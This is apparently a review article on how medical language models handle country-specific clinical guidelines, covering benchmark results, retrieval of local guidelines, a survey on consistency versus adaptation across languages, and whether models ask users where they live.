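| Qwen2.5 14B | 59.4% | 27.9% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, trained on the guidelines | 83.9% | 85.4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, searching the guidelines | 87.9% | 86.7% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, trained and searching | 94.0% | 93.3% |

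Guessing would score 50% on the true-or-false test, so Gemini's 79.3% is what a model would score if it knew about 59% of the answers and guessed the rest. Gemini also answered "true" too often, 63.3% of the time, although only half of the statements are true. It must have accepted about a third of the false statements while rejecting fewer than a tenth of the true ones. A Brazilian doctor who asks it to confirm a half-remembered dose is therefore at more risk than the overall score suggests.

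A wrong answer doesn't show which guideline the model relied on, because GPT-5.2 made up the false details rather than taking them from another country's guideline. Some of the true statements probably hold in every country. The benchmark also tests GPT-5.2 on questions it wrote itself, and the paper describes no check of the questions by clinicians.

The training experiment is the best evidence that the problem was missing knowledge of the guidelines, at least for a small model. Abonizio and colleagues had four language models rewrite the guidelines as paraphrases, encyclopaedia-style articles, and questions with answers. They trained Qwen2.5 14B on the result and then rewarded it for correct true-or-false verdicts. Its score on open questions rose from 27.9% to 85.4%, above every larger model in the comparison. Since training on the guidelines raised the score this much, neither the model's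 size nor a poor grasp of Portuguese can have been the main obstacle. However, the researchers withheld only the questions and answers for the test guidelines, so the model had still trained on paraphrases and articles based on them.

Training on the rewritten guidelines, before the rewards were introduced, lowered the model's average on five other tests, which included general knowledge and following instructions, from 68.8% to 64.1%. The study didn't measure how the training affects answers to a patient in Lisbon, who also writes in Portuguese. The trained model may simply have a new default guideline, which would suit a Brazilian hospital but wouldn't help anyone in Portugal.

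*JHealthBench-L* provides similar evidence from Japan. It tested 18 models and found that Japan-specific clinical criteria were one of their two main weaknesses. It also reports that further training on Japanese text improved their locally grounded answers.

Questions from local sources don't necessarily test local guidelines, however. In contrast to HealthBench-BR, *Beyond English benchmarks* (2026) presents 2,892 cases from Brazilian medical journals, covering diagnosis, tests and treatment in paired Portuguese and English versions. Journals tend to publish unusual cases, for which there may be no guideline. Bui and colleagues describe MMedBench, which gathers questions from national exams in six languages. Such exams mix questions that depend on the country with many that don't.

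### Restricting a model to the local text

If the model doesn't know the guideline, the obvious remedy is to supply it. That worked when Bergamaschi and colleagues gave Gemini models the matching BMJ edition, and when the Lille team attached a PDF. Hospitals can build this into software that searches a fixed library of their own guidelines and passes the relevant passages to the model.

Qwen2.5 14B, with no special training, answered 86.7% of the Brazilian open questions correctly when it could search the ministry's guidelines. That is higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro scored without searching. It is also higher than the score for Google's AI Overview, which searches the open web, even though that score counts only the questions AI Overview answered. When the search software matched keywords instead of meaning, Qwen's score on the open questions fell to 58.2%, though its true-or-false score rose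 slightly.

In a Brazilian study, a version of Qwen trained on the rewritten guidelines, but not yet with rewards, scored 73.9% on true-or-false statements with keyword search. The model without this training scored 90.0% with the same search. Abonizio and colleagues suggest that the trained model partly overrides the passages with what it learned in training. But the same version scored 94.8% on open questions with search by meaning, which would be surprising if it generally ignored the passages. The true-or-false format may explain the low score, because the training also made the model worse at following instructions. Adding the rewards raised the true-or-false score to 95.3%.

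Researchers tested the same approach with the infection guidelines of Oxford University Hospitals and gpt-oss-20b, an open model small enough for a hospital to run itself. The model attempted 186 of 200 simulated questions, and an automated grader marked 162 of those answers (87%) fully right. Without the guidelines, the same model got 21 of the 186 (11%) fully right, and GPT-5.4, a much stronger model, got 92 of 200 (46%). Some of the GPT-5.4 answers that didn't match Oxford's guidelines may well have been acceptable advice in another hospital.

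Infection specialists also reviewed the system's answers to 66 questions written by people. Of the 57 questions the guidelines covered, the system answered 46 (81%) fully correctly and 10 partly correctly. The guidelines did not cover the other nine, and the system recognised this for only five of them. It did worse on complicated cases, such as patients with kidney problems.

In *SafeLLM*, Ive, Jozsa and colleagues (2026) go further and don't let the model write the answer. The model picks one guideline from a fixed list. It then receives the text with numbered lines and returns only the numbers of the lines that answer the question, and the software prints those lines. The researchers tested this on guidelines from University College London Hospitals, an NHS trust in Somerset and NICE. The answers contained up to 95% of the medical terms in the reference answers.

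If the guideline is British, printing its original lines rules out one error described earlier, in which an answer combines British vocabulary with an American threshold. The model can still choose the wrong lines or leave out an important one.

### Someone still has to choose the text

In all three projects, the researchers chose whose guidelines the model could use before anyone asked a question. The Brazilian library held only Brazilian guidelines, and the Oxford library held only Oxford's. The model in *SafeLLM* does choose a guideline, but by medical topic, from a list that belongs to one hospital, one trust or NICE. The high scores therefore show that models can use the right text once they have it, but not that a system could find the right country's text in a library that holds several countries' guidelines.

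Searching such a library by similarity to the question could easily retrieve the wrong country's guideline. A question about a blood pressure of 134/84 would match passages in both the American and British hypertension guidelines, which share much of their vocabulary. Giving a model the wrong guideline could be worse than giving it no text, because the Gemini models did worse with the wrong region's edition than with only a location.

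The country may not be specific enough, either. NICE guidelines cover patients in both Leeds and Oxford, but hospitals in the two cities may recommend different antibiotics. A system built for one hospital avoids this problem because its users are nearly always treating that hospital's patients. A public chatbot would need the patient's location to filter its library by place before searching it.

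## Should the language of a question change the medical answer? Arguments and a survey

Experiments can measure whether a model's advice changes with the language of the question, but not whether it should. Bui and colleagues reviewed research on multilingual medical AI and found two positions, which they call consistency and adaptation, whose supporters rarely respond to each other's arguments. The researchers also asked 348 professionals to choose between the two.

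### The argument for consistency

The consistency position holds that a medical answer is correct because scientific evidence supports it, and that this evidence is the same in every language. So if a model gives conflicting answers to the same question in English and Hindi, at least one of them is wrong and may harm the person who receives it. This is plainly right for many questions. For example, the severity of a patient's depression doesn't depend on the language used to describe it, but Bui and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4o and Qwen3 underestimated severity in Chinese relative to English.

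Most multilingual medical tests implicitly take this position, because researchers translate the questions and keep one country's answers. They often do this because test questions are scarce in most languages. JMedBench, a Japanese benchmark, gives this reason for treating the English answers as correct.

The main difficulty for consistency is that countries with the same evidence issue different guidelines. Bui and colleagues give the example of osteoporosis, in which bones become weak and break easily. *Similarities and differences between European guidelines for the management of postmenopausal osteoporosis* reports that the national guidelines it reviewed all define the disease the same way but vary considerably in how they assess fracture risk.

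The *Postmenopausal Osteoporosis Treatment Algorithm* (2020) from AACE, the US association of clinical endocrinologists, covers patients with low bone density, a previous fragility fracture or a high ten-year fracture risk on the FRAX calculator. High risk means at least 20% for a major fracture or 3% for a hip fracture. According to a footnote, other countries may use different thresholds.

The German guideline comes from the DVO, an umbrella body for bone-health societies in German-speaking countries. Pfeil and Lange (2024), in *Update DVO-Leitlinie 2023*, explain that the guideline now uses the risk of a hip or spinal fracture over three years instead of ten. It recommends drug treatment once that risk reaches 3%, with bone-building drugs as the first choice once it reaches 10%. Bui and colleagues count about 50 variables in the German tool besides bone density, sex and age.

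Differences between guidelines can decide whether a patient takes a drug, even when they are described as "not fundamental". *Prevalence of Low Bone Density and Fracture Risk* cites estimates that the German threshold for women corresponds to FRAX risks of about 10% for a major fracture and 2.6% for a hip fracture. A woman with no previous fracture, bone density above the osteoporosis range, and FRAX risks of 15% and 2.8% would be below both American thresholds and above both German ones. The conversion is approximate, and a German doctor would use the DVO's own tables, so this example is an illustration and not a treatment recommendation.

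A supporter of consistency can accept all of this, because the example shows that the answer depends on the country, which doesn't mean it should depend on the language. On this view, a woman in Munich should get the German advice whether she asks in German, English or Turkish, and a woman in Chicago should get the American advice in all three. That seems right, and it counts against many of the translated tests, which fix one answer without stating a country. Test writers can avoid the problem by choosing questions that have the same answer everywhere. Native-speaking ophthalmologists wrote the questions in Multi-OphthaLingua, an eye-care set in seven languages, with this neutrality in mind.

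But the repaired position gives no instruction for the commonest case, in which the user hasn't named a country.

### The argument for adaptation

The argument for adaptation is that the right medical advice depends partly on the patient's health system. Stronger versions add that it also depends on local ideas about illness. Users often leave this context out, but the language of a question gives some information about where the writer lives. On this view, the answer should therefore be allowed to vary with the language.

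Inferring place from language is the weak step, since a question in Spanish could come from Madrid or Buenos Aires. Mor-Lan and colleagues found 20 places where Spanish has at least a million native speakers. They also give an example of how a wrong guess can cause harm. When asked in Spanish for the national emergency number, a model answered 911, which works in Mexico, but Spain's number is 112.

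Models that infer a country from the language tend to favor populous ones. Across the languages Mor-Lan and colleagues tested, models gave a place's answers more often the larger its population was (r = 0.64). Among Spanish-speaking countries, answers for Honduras, Bolivia, Nicaragua and El Salvador appeared less often than their share of the possible answers would predict. A model that adapts its answer to the language could therefore give a patient in Honduras advice meant for Mexico.

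A question in German doesn't settle which osteoporosis guideline applies either, although German looks like a better case for adaptation because it belongs to fewer countries. Austria has its own 2024 guideline, *Osteoporosis*, which uses an Austrian version of FRAX and ten-year fracture risks. The paper *Recommendations for the optimal use of bone forming agents in osteoporosis* states that Germany doesn't use FRAX. In Switzerland, the ten-year risk that counts as high rises with age, from about 10% at 50 to 30% at 72, according to *Impact of FRAXplus adjustments vs FRAX on fracture risk classification*. A model that answers every question in German from the DVO guideline would use the wrong rule for many patients in Vienna and Zurich.

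Even a language spoken mainly in one country doesn't reliably show where the user is, because migrants, travellers and people who grew up speaking another language at home may use it elsewhere. Wang and Suresh point out that these users often write in the language they find most comfortable, and that those who know least about local institutions are the least likely to notice that the advice is meant for another country.

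Research outside medicine suggests that naming the place works better than leaving models to infer it. In *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (2025), Veselovsky, Argin and colleagues found that models did better on English questions that stated the cultural context than on local-language questions that didn't, by 35% for a small Gemma 2 model and 22% for a larger one. Some of that gap could reflect the models' stronger English, since the language changed along with the context. *CULEMO* (2025), a test of how well models predict emotional reactions in different cultures, kept the local language and added only the country's name. GPT-4's accuracy rose by 21 points in Hindi but by just 1 in Spanish.

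Defenders of adaptation can reasonably reply that a model that ignores the language still follows some country's guideline. When the Lille researchers asked about brain imaging in French, the models mostly gave the American recommendation. A question in French is more likely to come from France than from the United States, so if the model has to guess, France is the better guess. This argument is stronger for Japanese than for Spanish, and it doesn't help the patients in Leeds and Ohio, who both write in English. It also justifies only a guess that the user can correct. Wang and Suresh recommend that a model that answers before the country is known begin by stating which one it has assumed.

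### What may change and what should stay the same

Much of the disagreement disappears once the two sides specify which parts of the answer should change. The age at which screening starts can legitimately differ between countries, but a drug works the same way in the body in every country, so a model that gives conflicting explanations of it in German and English has made a mistake in one of them.

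Calvo-Bartolomé, Aldana and colleagues (2025) took a step toward separating errors from legitimate differences in *Discrepancy Detection at the Data Level*. Their system compares answers about maternal and infant health in two languages and flags conflicts for a person to check. It separates factual conflicts, such as over what jaundice is, from cultural ones, such as over who assists in childbirth. A screening age fits neither category well. A conflict between 45 and 50 looks like a factual error because the age is a definite number, but both numbers can be right.

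A model can also give the same recommendation but present it differently. It can explain a test with a familiar comparison, use simpler words, or acknowledge that the family will want to discuss the decision. Few supporters of consistency would object to that. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) similarly allows localization to affect ChatGPT's language or tone, but not the substance or balance of the facts.

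It isn't obvious how that rule applies to clinical guidelines. Screening starts at 50 in England and 45 in the United States, and both facts are true wherever the patient lives. A model that gives a patient in Leeds the English age is choosing the fact that applies, without altering either one. A strict reader of the rule might still object that leaving out the American age changes the balance.

Adapting answers to a country is harder to defend for traditional treatments than for clinical guidelines. Some researchers argue that tests for Chinese models should cover traditional Chinese medicine, and the Africa Health Check benchmark criticises models for defaulting to Western treatments where many people rely on herbal ones. A guideline committee that sets a different threshold has at least weighed the evidence, but a remedy's popularity doesn't show that it works. A model can discuss a remedy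 the patient may already be taking, including the risks of combining it with prescribed drugs, without recommending it.

### What 348 professionals chose

The survey by Bui and colleagues began by explaining that AI systems sometimes answer a medical question differently depending on its language, even when the content is "completely identical". It then asked which of two opinions respondents were more inclined to support:

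- "The language in which the question is asked should not influence the answer", because the answer should depend only on current scientific knowledge.
- Language is part of cultural identity, which brings its own concepts of illness and healing. The answer should therefore refer to "the medical practices applicable within the cultural framework" of the question's language.

Respondents could also write their own answer. The researchers assigned these answers to one of the two positions where possible and excluded the rest, which came to less than 5%.

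The researchers recruited respondents through professional networks, mailing lists and Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Respondents were citizens of Germany, Spain or the United States, or worked there, and could answer in English, German or Spanish. The table also includes results from a later test in which language models played members of each profession.

| Profession | Respondents in Germany, Spain and the US | People who chose consistency | Models that chose consistency |
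|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 60, 57, 53 | 53.7% | 83.6% |
| Language technology | 53, 21, 47 | 61.2% | 80.0% |
| Anthropology | 17, 20, 20 | 19.2% | 16.2% |

(The percentages for people give each country equal weight.)

Anthropologists favoured adaptation, with at least 75% choosing it in every country. Medical respondents were divided, with 65% favouring consistency in Germany, 53% in Spain and 43% in the United States. Bui and colleagues tested whether each group's preference differed from an even split. The difference was significant (p < 0.05) for anthropologists in all three countries and for medical respondents in Germany, but not for medical respondents in Spain or the United States, or for language-technology respondents in any country.

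They conclude that neither position has a consensus, and the results support this. But a non-significant test doesn't show that a group is evenly divided, especially when the group is small. Among the 21 Spanish respondents in language technology, even a 15 to 6 majority would not have been significant.

The difference between American and German medical respondents was also significant, but the rounded percentages give a p-value of about 0.02, which would not be significant after a standard correction for comparing three pairs of countries. Bui and colleagues suggest that American clinicians are more aware of cultural differences. Their evidence is that the share of medical papers indexed under culture-related terms is highest in the United States, followed by Spain and then Germany, the same order as support for adaptation. With only three countries, two unrelated rankings would match one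 time in six.

The professional groups were also loosely defined. The medical group included people who didn't expect to graduate until as late as 2030, and 18 of its 170 members had no qualification beyond high school. Prolific has no category for language-technology researchers, so the team screened people who worked in information technology by asking them to complete the phrase "Attention is all you...", the title of a famous 2017 paper. Many programmers could do that. Only three of the 47 Americans in this group reported a doctorate.

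### Models misjudged the professionals

Surveys are slow and expensive, so Bui and colleagues tested whether models could predict the result. They told 11 open models to answer as someone in one of the three professions working in one of the three countries. Each model answered 20 times per combination in English, German and Spanish, with the options shuffled.

The models came close for anthropologists but greatly overestimated support for consistency among people in medicine and language technology. The paper describes the model percentages in the table as averages over all three languages, but they match its figures for English prompts. Its detailed counts for all three languages give 82% for medicine, 78% for language technology and 19% for anthropology, so the conclusion is the same with either set of figures.

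Those counts also show that, for medicine, the models got the order of the countries wrong. This is a larger error than the one Bui and colleagues report, which is that the models failed to reproduce the differences between countries. The models chose consistency most often when playing Americans, in about 90% of answers, compared with 79% for Germans and 77% for Spaniards. Among the people surveyed, Americans were the least likely to choose it, at 43%.

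The language of the question changed Aya Expanse 32B's opinion on whether language should matter. With no profession or country assigned, the model chose adaptation in all 20 English runs and all 20 German runs, but consistency in all 20 Spanish runs.

A model's stated opinion is a poor guide to its behaviour, so Bui and colleagues aren't justified in inferring that deployed medical systems probably lean towards consistency as well. Without an assigned role, Qwen3.5 9B chose consistency, the view that language shouldn't affect the answer, in 48 of 60 runs. But when Wang and Suresh tested the same model on legal and administrative questions that named no country, it gave answers for China 68% of the time when asked in Chinese and 3% of the time when asked in English.

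### What the survey can't settle

The survey records what professionals prefer, and it didn't include patients as a group. Bui and colleagues found no study that tests whether consistent or adapted answers leave people better off. Such a study might give migrants one kind of answer or the other and record whether they booked the right test or saw the right doctor. All three countries in the survey are wealthy and Western. Bui and colleagues expect more support for adaptation where traditional medicine plays a larger role, but they have no data on this.

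The wording is a more basic problem. The two options contrast science with culture, and neither mentions countries or guidelines. A doctor might think that a patient in Leeds should get NICE's advice whatever language the question is in. The first option fits her view that language shouldn't matter, but it also requires an answer based only on science, and NICE considers costs as well. The second fits her view that medical practice varies, but it ties the practice to the language. She could reasonably choose either, so we can't tell from the percentages how many respondents want models to follow local guidelines.

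Some respondents raised similar objections. In 13 of the 44 relevant comments, respondents wanted the medical content to stay the same while its presentation adapted to the reader. In eight, they pointed out that language and culture are different, and in three, they criticised the forced choice.

Neither option lets the model ask which country the patient is in, though asking could satisfy both sides when the answer depends on local guidelines. But Wang and Suresh warn that frequent questions make a chatbot tedious to use and may burden newcomers who don't yet know the local terms, and that an answer covering several countries can become too long to read. They suggest asking only when the rules vary by place and the user hasn't named a place.

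## Whether models ask where the user is

Someone in Leeds and someone in Ohio could both type "My blood pressure was 134/84. Is that high?" without saying where they live. Most of the experiments so far either supplied the country or checked which country's guideline the answer matched. But a model could also respond to the missing information, for example by asking where the user lives.

### Four ways to answer 134/84

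A model can assume a country without saying so. For example, "Yes, that is stage 1 hypertension" can be correct under the American threshold but wrong under the British one. A reader in the UK couldn't tell from that answer that the model had used the American threshold.

A model can assume a country and say so: "In the United States this counts as stage 1 hypertension. If you live elsewhere, tell me where, because the threshold may differ." A reader in Leeds can then correct the assumption if they notice the second sentence. Wang and Suresh recommend this approach for legal and administrative questions.

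A model can give the answer for several countries: "American guidelines call this stage 1 hypertension. In England the diagnosis starts at 140/90, so you wouldn't have it." Readers can then pick the part that applies where they live. This doesn't help readers whose country isn't listed, and the answer soon gets long. To explain treatment, the American part alone would have to cover diabetes, kidney disease, previous strokes and ten-year cardiovascular risk.

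Or the model can ask, "Which country do you live in? Guidelines set the threshold in different places." This adds a turn for the user, but it may make other questions unnecessary. If the user lives in England, the model needs no more information for the diagnosis, because 134/84 is below both of NICE's thresholds. If the user lives in the United States, the model still has to ask about diabetes and other factors that affect treatment before it can say whether drugs should start now.

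A model can also give the lifestyle advice that both guidelines share and then ask for the country. But even shared advice can depend on facts the user hasn't given. *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025) describes a chatbot that recommended more potassium without considering illnesses or medicines that could make extra potassium dangerous.

Every response except silently applying one guideline requires the model to have learned that the guidelines differ. A model that has learned only the 130/80 threshold has no basis for asking where the user lives. So when a model doesn't ask, it may be because it lacks this knowledge, not because it tends to avoid asking questions.

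### When the question is worth an extra turn

Whether a model should ask where the user is depends on the chance *p* that the user lives outside the model's default country, the harm *H* of following the wrong guideline, and the inconvenience *c* of an extra turn. Assuming the default country causes an average harm of *pH*, while asking causes only *c* if every user replies and the model then gives the right local advice. Asking is therefore better when *p* is greater than *c/H*.

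This example uses invented numbers for the blood pressure question. The model follows the American guideline by default, and asking where the user is adds one turn, so *c* is 1 when measured in extra turns. If following the wrong guideline is as bad as 20 extra turns, asking is better than not asking when *p* is above 5%.

For the other two responses, we also suppose that reading a stated assumption takes 0.1 turns, and that half of the users outside the United States notice it and spend a turn correcting it. We suppose that reading a list covering the United States and England takes 0.3 turns, and that half of the users outside the United States live in England. The table shows the average burden of each response, in turns.

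| Response | *p* = 0.5% | *p* = 5% | *p* = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume silently | 0.10 | 1.00 | 6.00 |
| Assume and say so | 0.15 | 0.63 | 3.25 |
| Give both countries' answers | 0.35 | 0.80 | 3.30 |
| Ask | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Saying nothing about the country has the lowest penalty when the country is almost certain, stating an assumption does when it is fairly certain, and asking does when it is uncertain. The list does badly here because it leaves out so many people's countries. If everyone outside the United States lived in England, the list's penalty would be 0.3 turns in every column, always lower than the penalty for asking.

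The harm also depends on the medical question. The 60-year-old is due for bowel screening in both Ohio and Leeds, so *H* is zero and asking for the country would waste a turn. Software could check whether the country matters before the model answers. *A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating patient-context ambiguity in health queries* (2026) describes a framework that uses a map of medical knowledge to identify which missing fact would decide between the plausible answers, and tries to obtain that fact before answering. To handle countries, such a map would need to record where their guidelines differ.

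The most doubtful assumption is that the model gives the right local advice once it knows the country. With *p* at 30%, asking is better than not asking only if the model then gives the right advice to at least one in six users outside the United States. The older models in Nguyen and colleagues' antibiotic study gave the right Norwegian dose in only 6% of cases, so asking Norwegian patients where they lived would seldom have helped them. It might even have made things worse, because a patient who has just typed "Norway" has good reason to think that the dose the model gives next is the Norwegian one.

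### In an emergency, advice comes first

An extra turn does much more harm when the patient may be in danger. If the delay would cause one user in 50 harm equivalent to 1,000 turns, the average harm from asking rises from 1 turn to 21. At a *p* of 30%, asking would save only 6 turns.

Someone with crushing chest pain needs to hear "call your local emergency number now", which is right in every country. The model can ask where they are afterwards. Guessing the number is riskier, as in Mor-Lan and colleagues' example of 911 for Spain. HealthBench includes criteria that reward putting the instruction to call for help first. *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) reproduces one for a patient whose bleeding won't stop. That criterion gives the maximum 10 points for telling the user to call for help in the first one or two sentences.

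It often isn't clear whether a case is an emergency. The model should then ask about danger signs before asking which country the user is in. A checklist item in *ClinConsensus* (2026), a benchmark for Chinese medical models, gives shortness of breath, bluish lips and fainting as examples of such signs.

A model can ask several questions and still assume the user's country. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) gives an example from May 2026, in which a user told ChatGPT-5.5 only that they felt dizzy and wanted to know what to do. The researchers thought the model should give brief safety precautions and ask for the missing facts. It first gave self-care advice, a long list of symptoms that would justify calling 911, and some possible causes, and only then asked four questions, about spinning or faintness, food and drink, danger signs, and walking. It didn't ask which country the user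 was in, although it had already given the American emergency number.

This is a single answer, and the researchers used ChatGPT's website, which may have given the model an American location. But it shows why counting clarifying questions doesn't measure how often models ask about the user's country.

### How often models ask anything

The closest measurements group all clarifying questions together, so they show how often models ask for clarification in general but not how often they ask which country the user is in.

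In *Towards Better Health Conversations*, a Google study by Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025), 130 people in the United States discussed their own health questions with two chatbots. One was Gemini 2.5 Flash without special tuning, and the other was a version that the team had tuned to seek context. In the conversations that participants shared, 8.0% of the untuned model's first replies contained a clarifying question, 1.8% contained only a more open question, such as what the user hoped to achieve, and 90.1% contained no question. The tuned version asked a clarifying question in 87.7% of its first replies, so developers can change how often a model asks. But the results can't show whether either chatbot would ask users elsewhere about their country, because everyone in the study lived in the United States and defaulting to American guidelines would have suited them all.

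Hua and colleagues measured whether models ask for more information when they should. They turned real medical exchanges into pathis messages that reveal the facts in stages, and tested 11 models on 269 of these stages. At 74 of them, the model should have asked for more information before recommending any care. The models did so in 19.0% of their answers at those stages, which rose to 33.5% with a short instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented. The most common mistake was to recommend non-urgent care too early.

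The models also asked at the wrong times. Without the instruction, when a model's answer mainly asked for information, asking was the right step 33.7% of the time on average. With the instruction, this rose to 71.7%.

GPT-5.5 assigned each answer to one of four actions. An answer that recommended a doctor's visit and ended with a question could count as a recommendation, so the 19.0% is not the share of answers that contained a question. The researchers also limited answers to about 225 words, which may have affected 14.3% of those given without the instruction. Models often put their questions last, so the limit could have cut some off. The benchmark also leaves out local access to care, which Hua and colleagues acknowledge can affect the right action.

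Newer models have been scored on HealthBench Professional, a set of 525 conversations in which clinicians consult a model. *InclusionMed* (2026) sorted the benchmark's scoring criteria into eight categories by what they assess. On the criteria for gathering and clarifying information, ten leading models had pass rates, weighted by points, from 55.2% (DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) to 74.2% (GPT-6 Astra). This was the weakest category for seven of the ten models.

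Those percentages are much higher than 19.0%, but they don't show that newer models ask more often, because they are shares of criteria passed and the users were clinicians, who may volunteer more of the relevant facts than patients do.

The same models did best on a category called context and resource adaptation, with a median of 79.7%. This is weak evidence that models adapt well to the user's country, because only 27 of the 2,331 criteria and checks in the five benchmarks that *InclusionMed* covers belong to that category. The researchers could identify a country for 338 of the 1,034 tasks, and it was the United States in 318 of them.

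Other scores combine asking for context with responding to it. Context awareness was one of the two main weaknesses of the 18 models on *JHealthBench-L*, which comes from HealthBench. Ravichandran and colleagues explain that this category in HealthBench covers both asking clarifying questions and responding to details such as regional constraints. A low score could therefore mean that a model didn't ask for the country or that it ignored a country the user had given.

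The way researchers select cases can also exclude the ones where asking a question matters most. *LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) collected cases from online medical forums and included context-seeking as one of five themes. It kept a case only if the patient's account contained more than half of the facts on a checklist of what a doctor would need. This excluded posts with so little detail that a good doctor would have to start by asking questions.

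### Asking when invited, and being noticed

Models request a lot of information when the task is designed for it. In *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026), models worked through clinical cases in rounds and could request information in each one. The 32 models listed averaged between 2.6 requests (Mistral 3.1 Medium) and 12.0 (Claude Opus 4.5) in the first round. Models that request nothing in ordinary chat are therefore probably able to generate questions, but even a model that requests a dozen findings may never request the user's country.

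Users seem willing to answer a chatbot's questions. In a small interview study by Sayres and colleagues, eight of ten participants preferred a chatbot that asked questions for four turns before answering over one that answered immediately. In the later comparison with 130 people, participants rated the question-asking version as more helpful and better tailored to them, but had no clear preference about which one to use in future. A question about the user's country should bother people less than four turns of questions, since they can answer it in a word or two.

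Where a chatbot places its questions can affect whether users answer them. When a chatbot put questions at the end or in the middle of long answers, only one of ten participants answered any of them directly. Some hadn't noticed the questions, and one thought they were rhetorical. Sayres and colleagues then tried a layout that showed the current answer in one column and the questions in another. If a model asks the patient in Leeds "Where do you live?" after six paragraphs of American advice, that may be no better than assuming the patient is in the US without asking.

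### Experiments that leave no room for a question

Most experiments on switching can't show whether a model would ask where the user is, because they don't let it ask. In *Implicit Geographic Inference in LLM Medical Triage*, the model had to answer in a fixed form with no place for the question Wong recommends, "Where are you currently located?" The form had a free-text field for reasoning, where the model could have stated an assumption about the country but didn't. But that field was meant for medical reasoning, so the omission is only weak evidence that the model assumed a country without saying so.

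Prompts can also discourage models from asking questions, as Zeng and colleagues' reworded prompts probably did in the bowel screening study. To measure the effect of missing facts, *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) used a prompt that told a model to base its answer on medical guidelines, without naming a country, and forbade it to ask questions. The model answered 58% to 69% of the test questions correctly with limited information, and 86% to 91% with all of it. The missing facts were clinical, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of leaving out the country.

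CPGBench doesn't test whether a model asks for the user's country without being told to, although the question appears in the instructions for writing its conversations. *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* gives those instructions, which DeepSeek-R1 followed when it wrote the conversations. Under those instructions, the model was to ask the user for the country if it was crucial and the guideline didn't specify it.

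With only a small change, an existing method could measure how often models ask which country the user is in. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) cut the second half of the user's last message in 50 HealthBench conversations and checked whether models responded with a clarifying question, an expression of uncertainty or an acknowledgement that facts were missing. A test for countries would remove only the location, use cases on which guidelines differ, and record which of the four responses the model gives. It should also include cases on which guidelines agree, to catch models that ask about the country every time.

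### Locations the product already has

A chat product that already has the user's location from their account, their internet address or an earlier conversation may not need to ask for it. A developer's claims about this need two checks, one that the product passes the location to the model and another that the model then follows the local guideline.

OpenAI's published rule on localisation doesn't specify which guideline a user in Leeds should get. In Google's study of paired cases, the researchers supplied the location themselves, so the study tested only how a model responds to a location it is given. The results don't show what the Gemini app does with a location it has detected.

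Researchers could test the whole product using Żatuchin's method of querying ChatGPT through internet connections in different countries. They could enter the blood pressure case from Leeds and from Ohio, once with location access on and once with it off in each place.

Earlier conversations can contain facts that change the right answer. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) uses the chat histories of 1,252 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, which included 15,555 health conversations. Gemini 3.1 Pro rated between 20.6% and 26.3% of these conversations as high-risk, depending on the country. When it was also given what the user had revealed in earlier conversations, such as illnesses and family circumstances, the share rose by 13 to 17 percentage points. No clinician checked these ratings, and the increase may only reflect that the grader had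 more information in which to find risks. The ratings also didn't compare the advice with national guidelines. Defaulting to American guidelines would have been wrong for users in all four countries, but the study doesn't measure how often ChatGPT did so.

A stored location describes the user, who isn't always the patient. In that study, 46% to 64% of health conversations were about the user's own health, depending on the country. The rest were about someone else or didn't make clear whose health was at issue. If someone in London asks about a parent in Lagos, a product that applies NICE's guideline because the account is British will give the wrong answer without any sign of a problem.

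Mentioning the location would take only a sentence, such as "Since your account says you're in England, I've used the English guideline." With the invented numbers above, if the stored location is wrong for 2% of patients, the expected loss is about 0.3 turns if the model states its assumption, 0.4 if it assumes silently and 1 if it asks.

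## How scoring criteria reward asking, and when they assume a country themselves

In HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of 5,000 health conversations, doctors chose the scoring criteria separately for each conversation, so whether a model gains or loses marks by asking where the user lives can depend on the conversation. Developers now also train models on these criteria, so a criterion that makes sense in only one country can affect the advice patients get in another.

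### How HealthBench scores a reply

Every HealthBench conversation ends with a message from the user, and the model writes the next reply. Doctors wrote a rubric for each conversation, listing criteria worth between −10 and +10 points each. A reply gains points for doing what a good reply should do and loses them for errors and dangers. Each conversation has about 11 criteria on average (Ye, Yue and colleagues, 2025, *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning*).

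An automated grader, normally GPT-4.1, checks the reply against one criterion at a time and gives no partial credit. Under its instructions, which *JHealthBench-L* reproduces, a reply must meet every part of a criterion but needn't include every example that follows words like "such as".

The score for a conversation is the points for all the criteria the reply meets, divided by the sum of the positive points:

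score = (points for criteria met, positive and negative) ÷ (all positive points available)

A reply that makes serious errors can therefore score below zero. The overall result is the mean over all conversations, clipped to between 0 and 1. Ravichandran and colleagues instead clip each conversation's score before averaging, which favors models that sometimes score below zero. For two conversations with scores of 1.0 and −0.5, the mean is 0.25, but clipping each score first would raise it to 0.5.

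HealthBench sorts its conversations into seven themes, two of which concern the user's circumstances. In the 594 context-seeking conversations, an important fact is missing and the model should notice and ask for it. The 1,098 global health conversations test whether the model adapts its advice to local resources, diseases and customs. Each scoring criterion belongs to one of five axes, such as accuracy or completeness. The context awareness axis covers both asking for facts and using them.

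In OpenAI's English results, GPT-4.1 scored 0.377 on context-seeking, the lowest of the seven themes, and 0.398 on global health, compared with 0.661 on emergency referrals. *Filling the clinical gaps in the benchmark* (Hisada, Endo and colleagues, 2025) reproduces these results.

HealthBench doesn't always reward asking questions. In one conversation that Ravichandran and colleagues describe, the user demands a single cause for a headache and refuses to give more information. A reply earns points for being suitably cautious and for recommending a professional. In another, a clinician's patient with drug-resistant tuberculosis has falling oxygen levels, and a reply earns 5 points for being relevant and not seeking unnecessary context.

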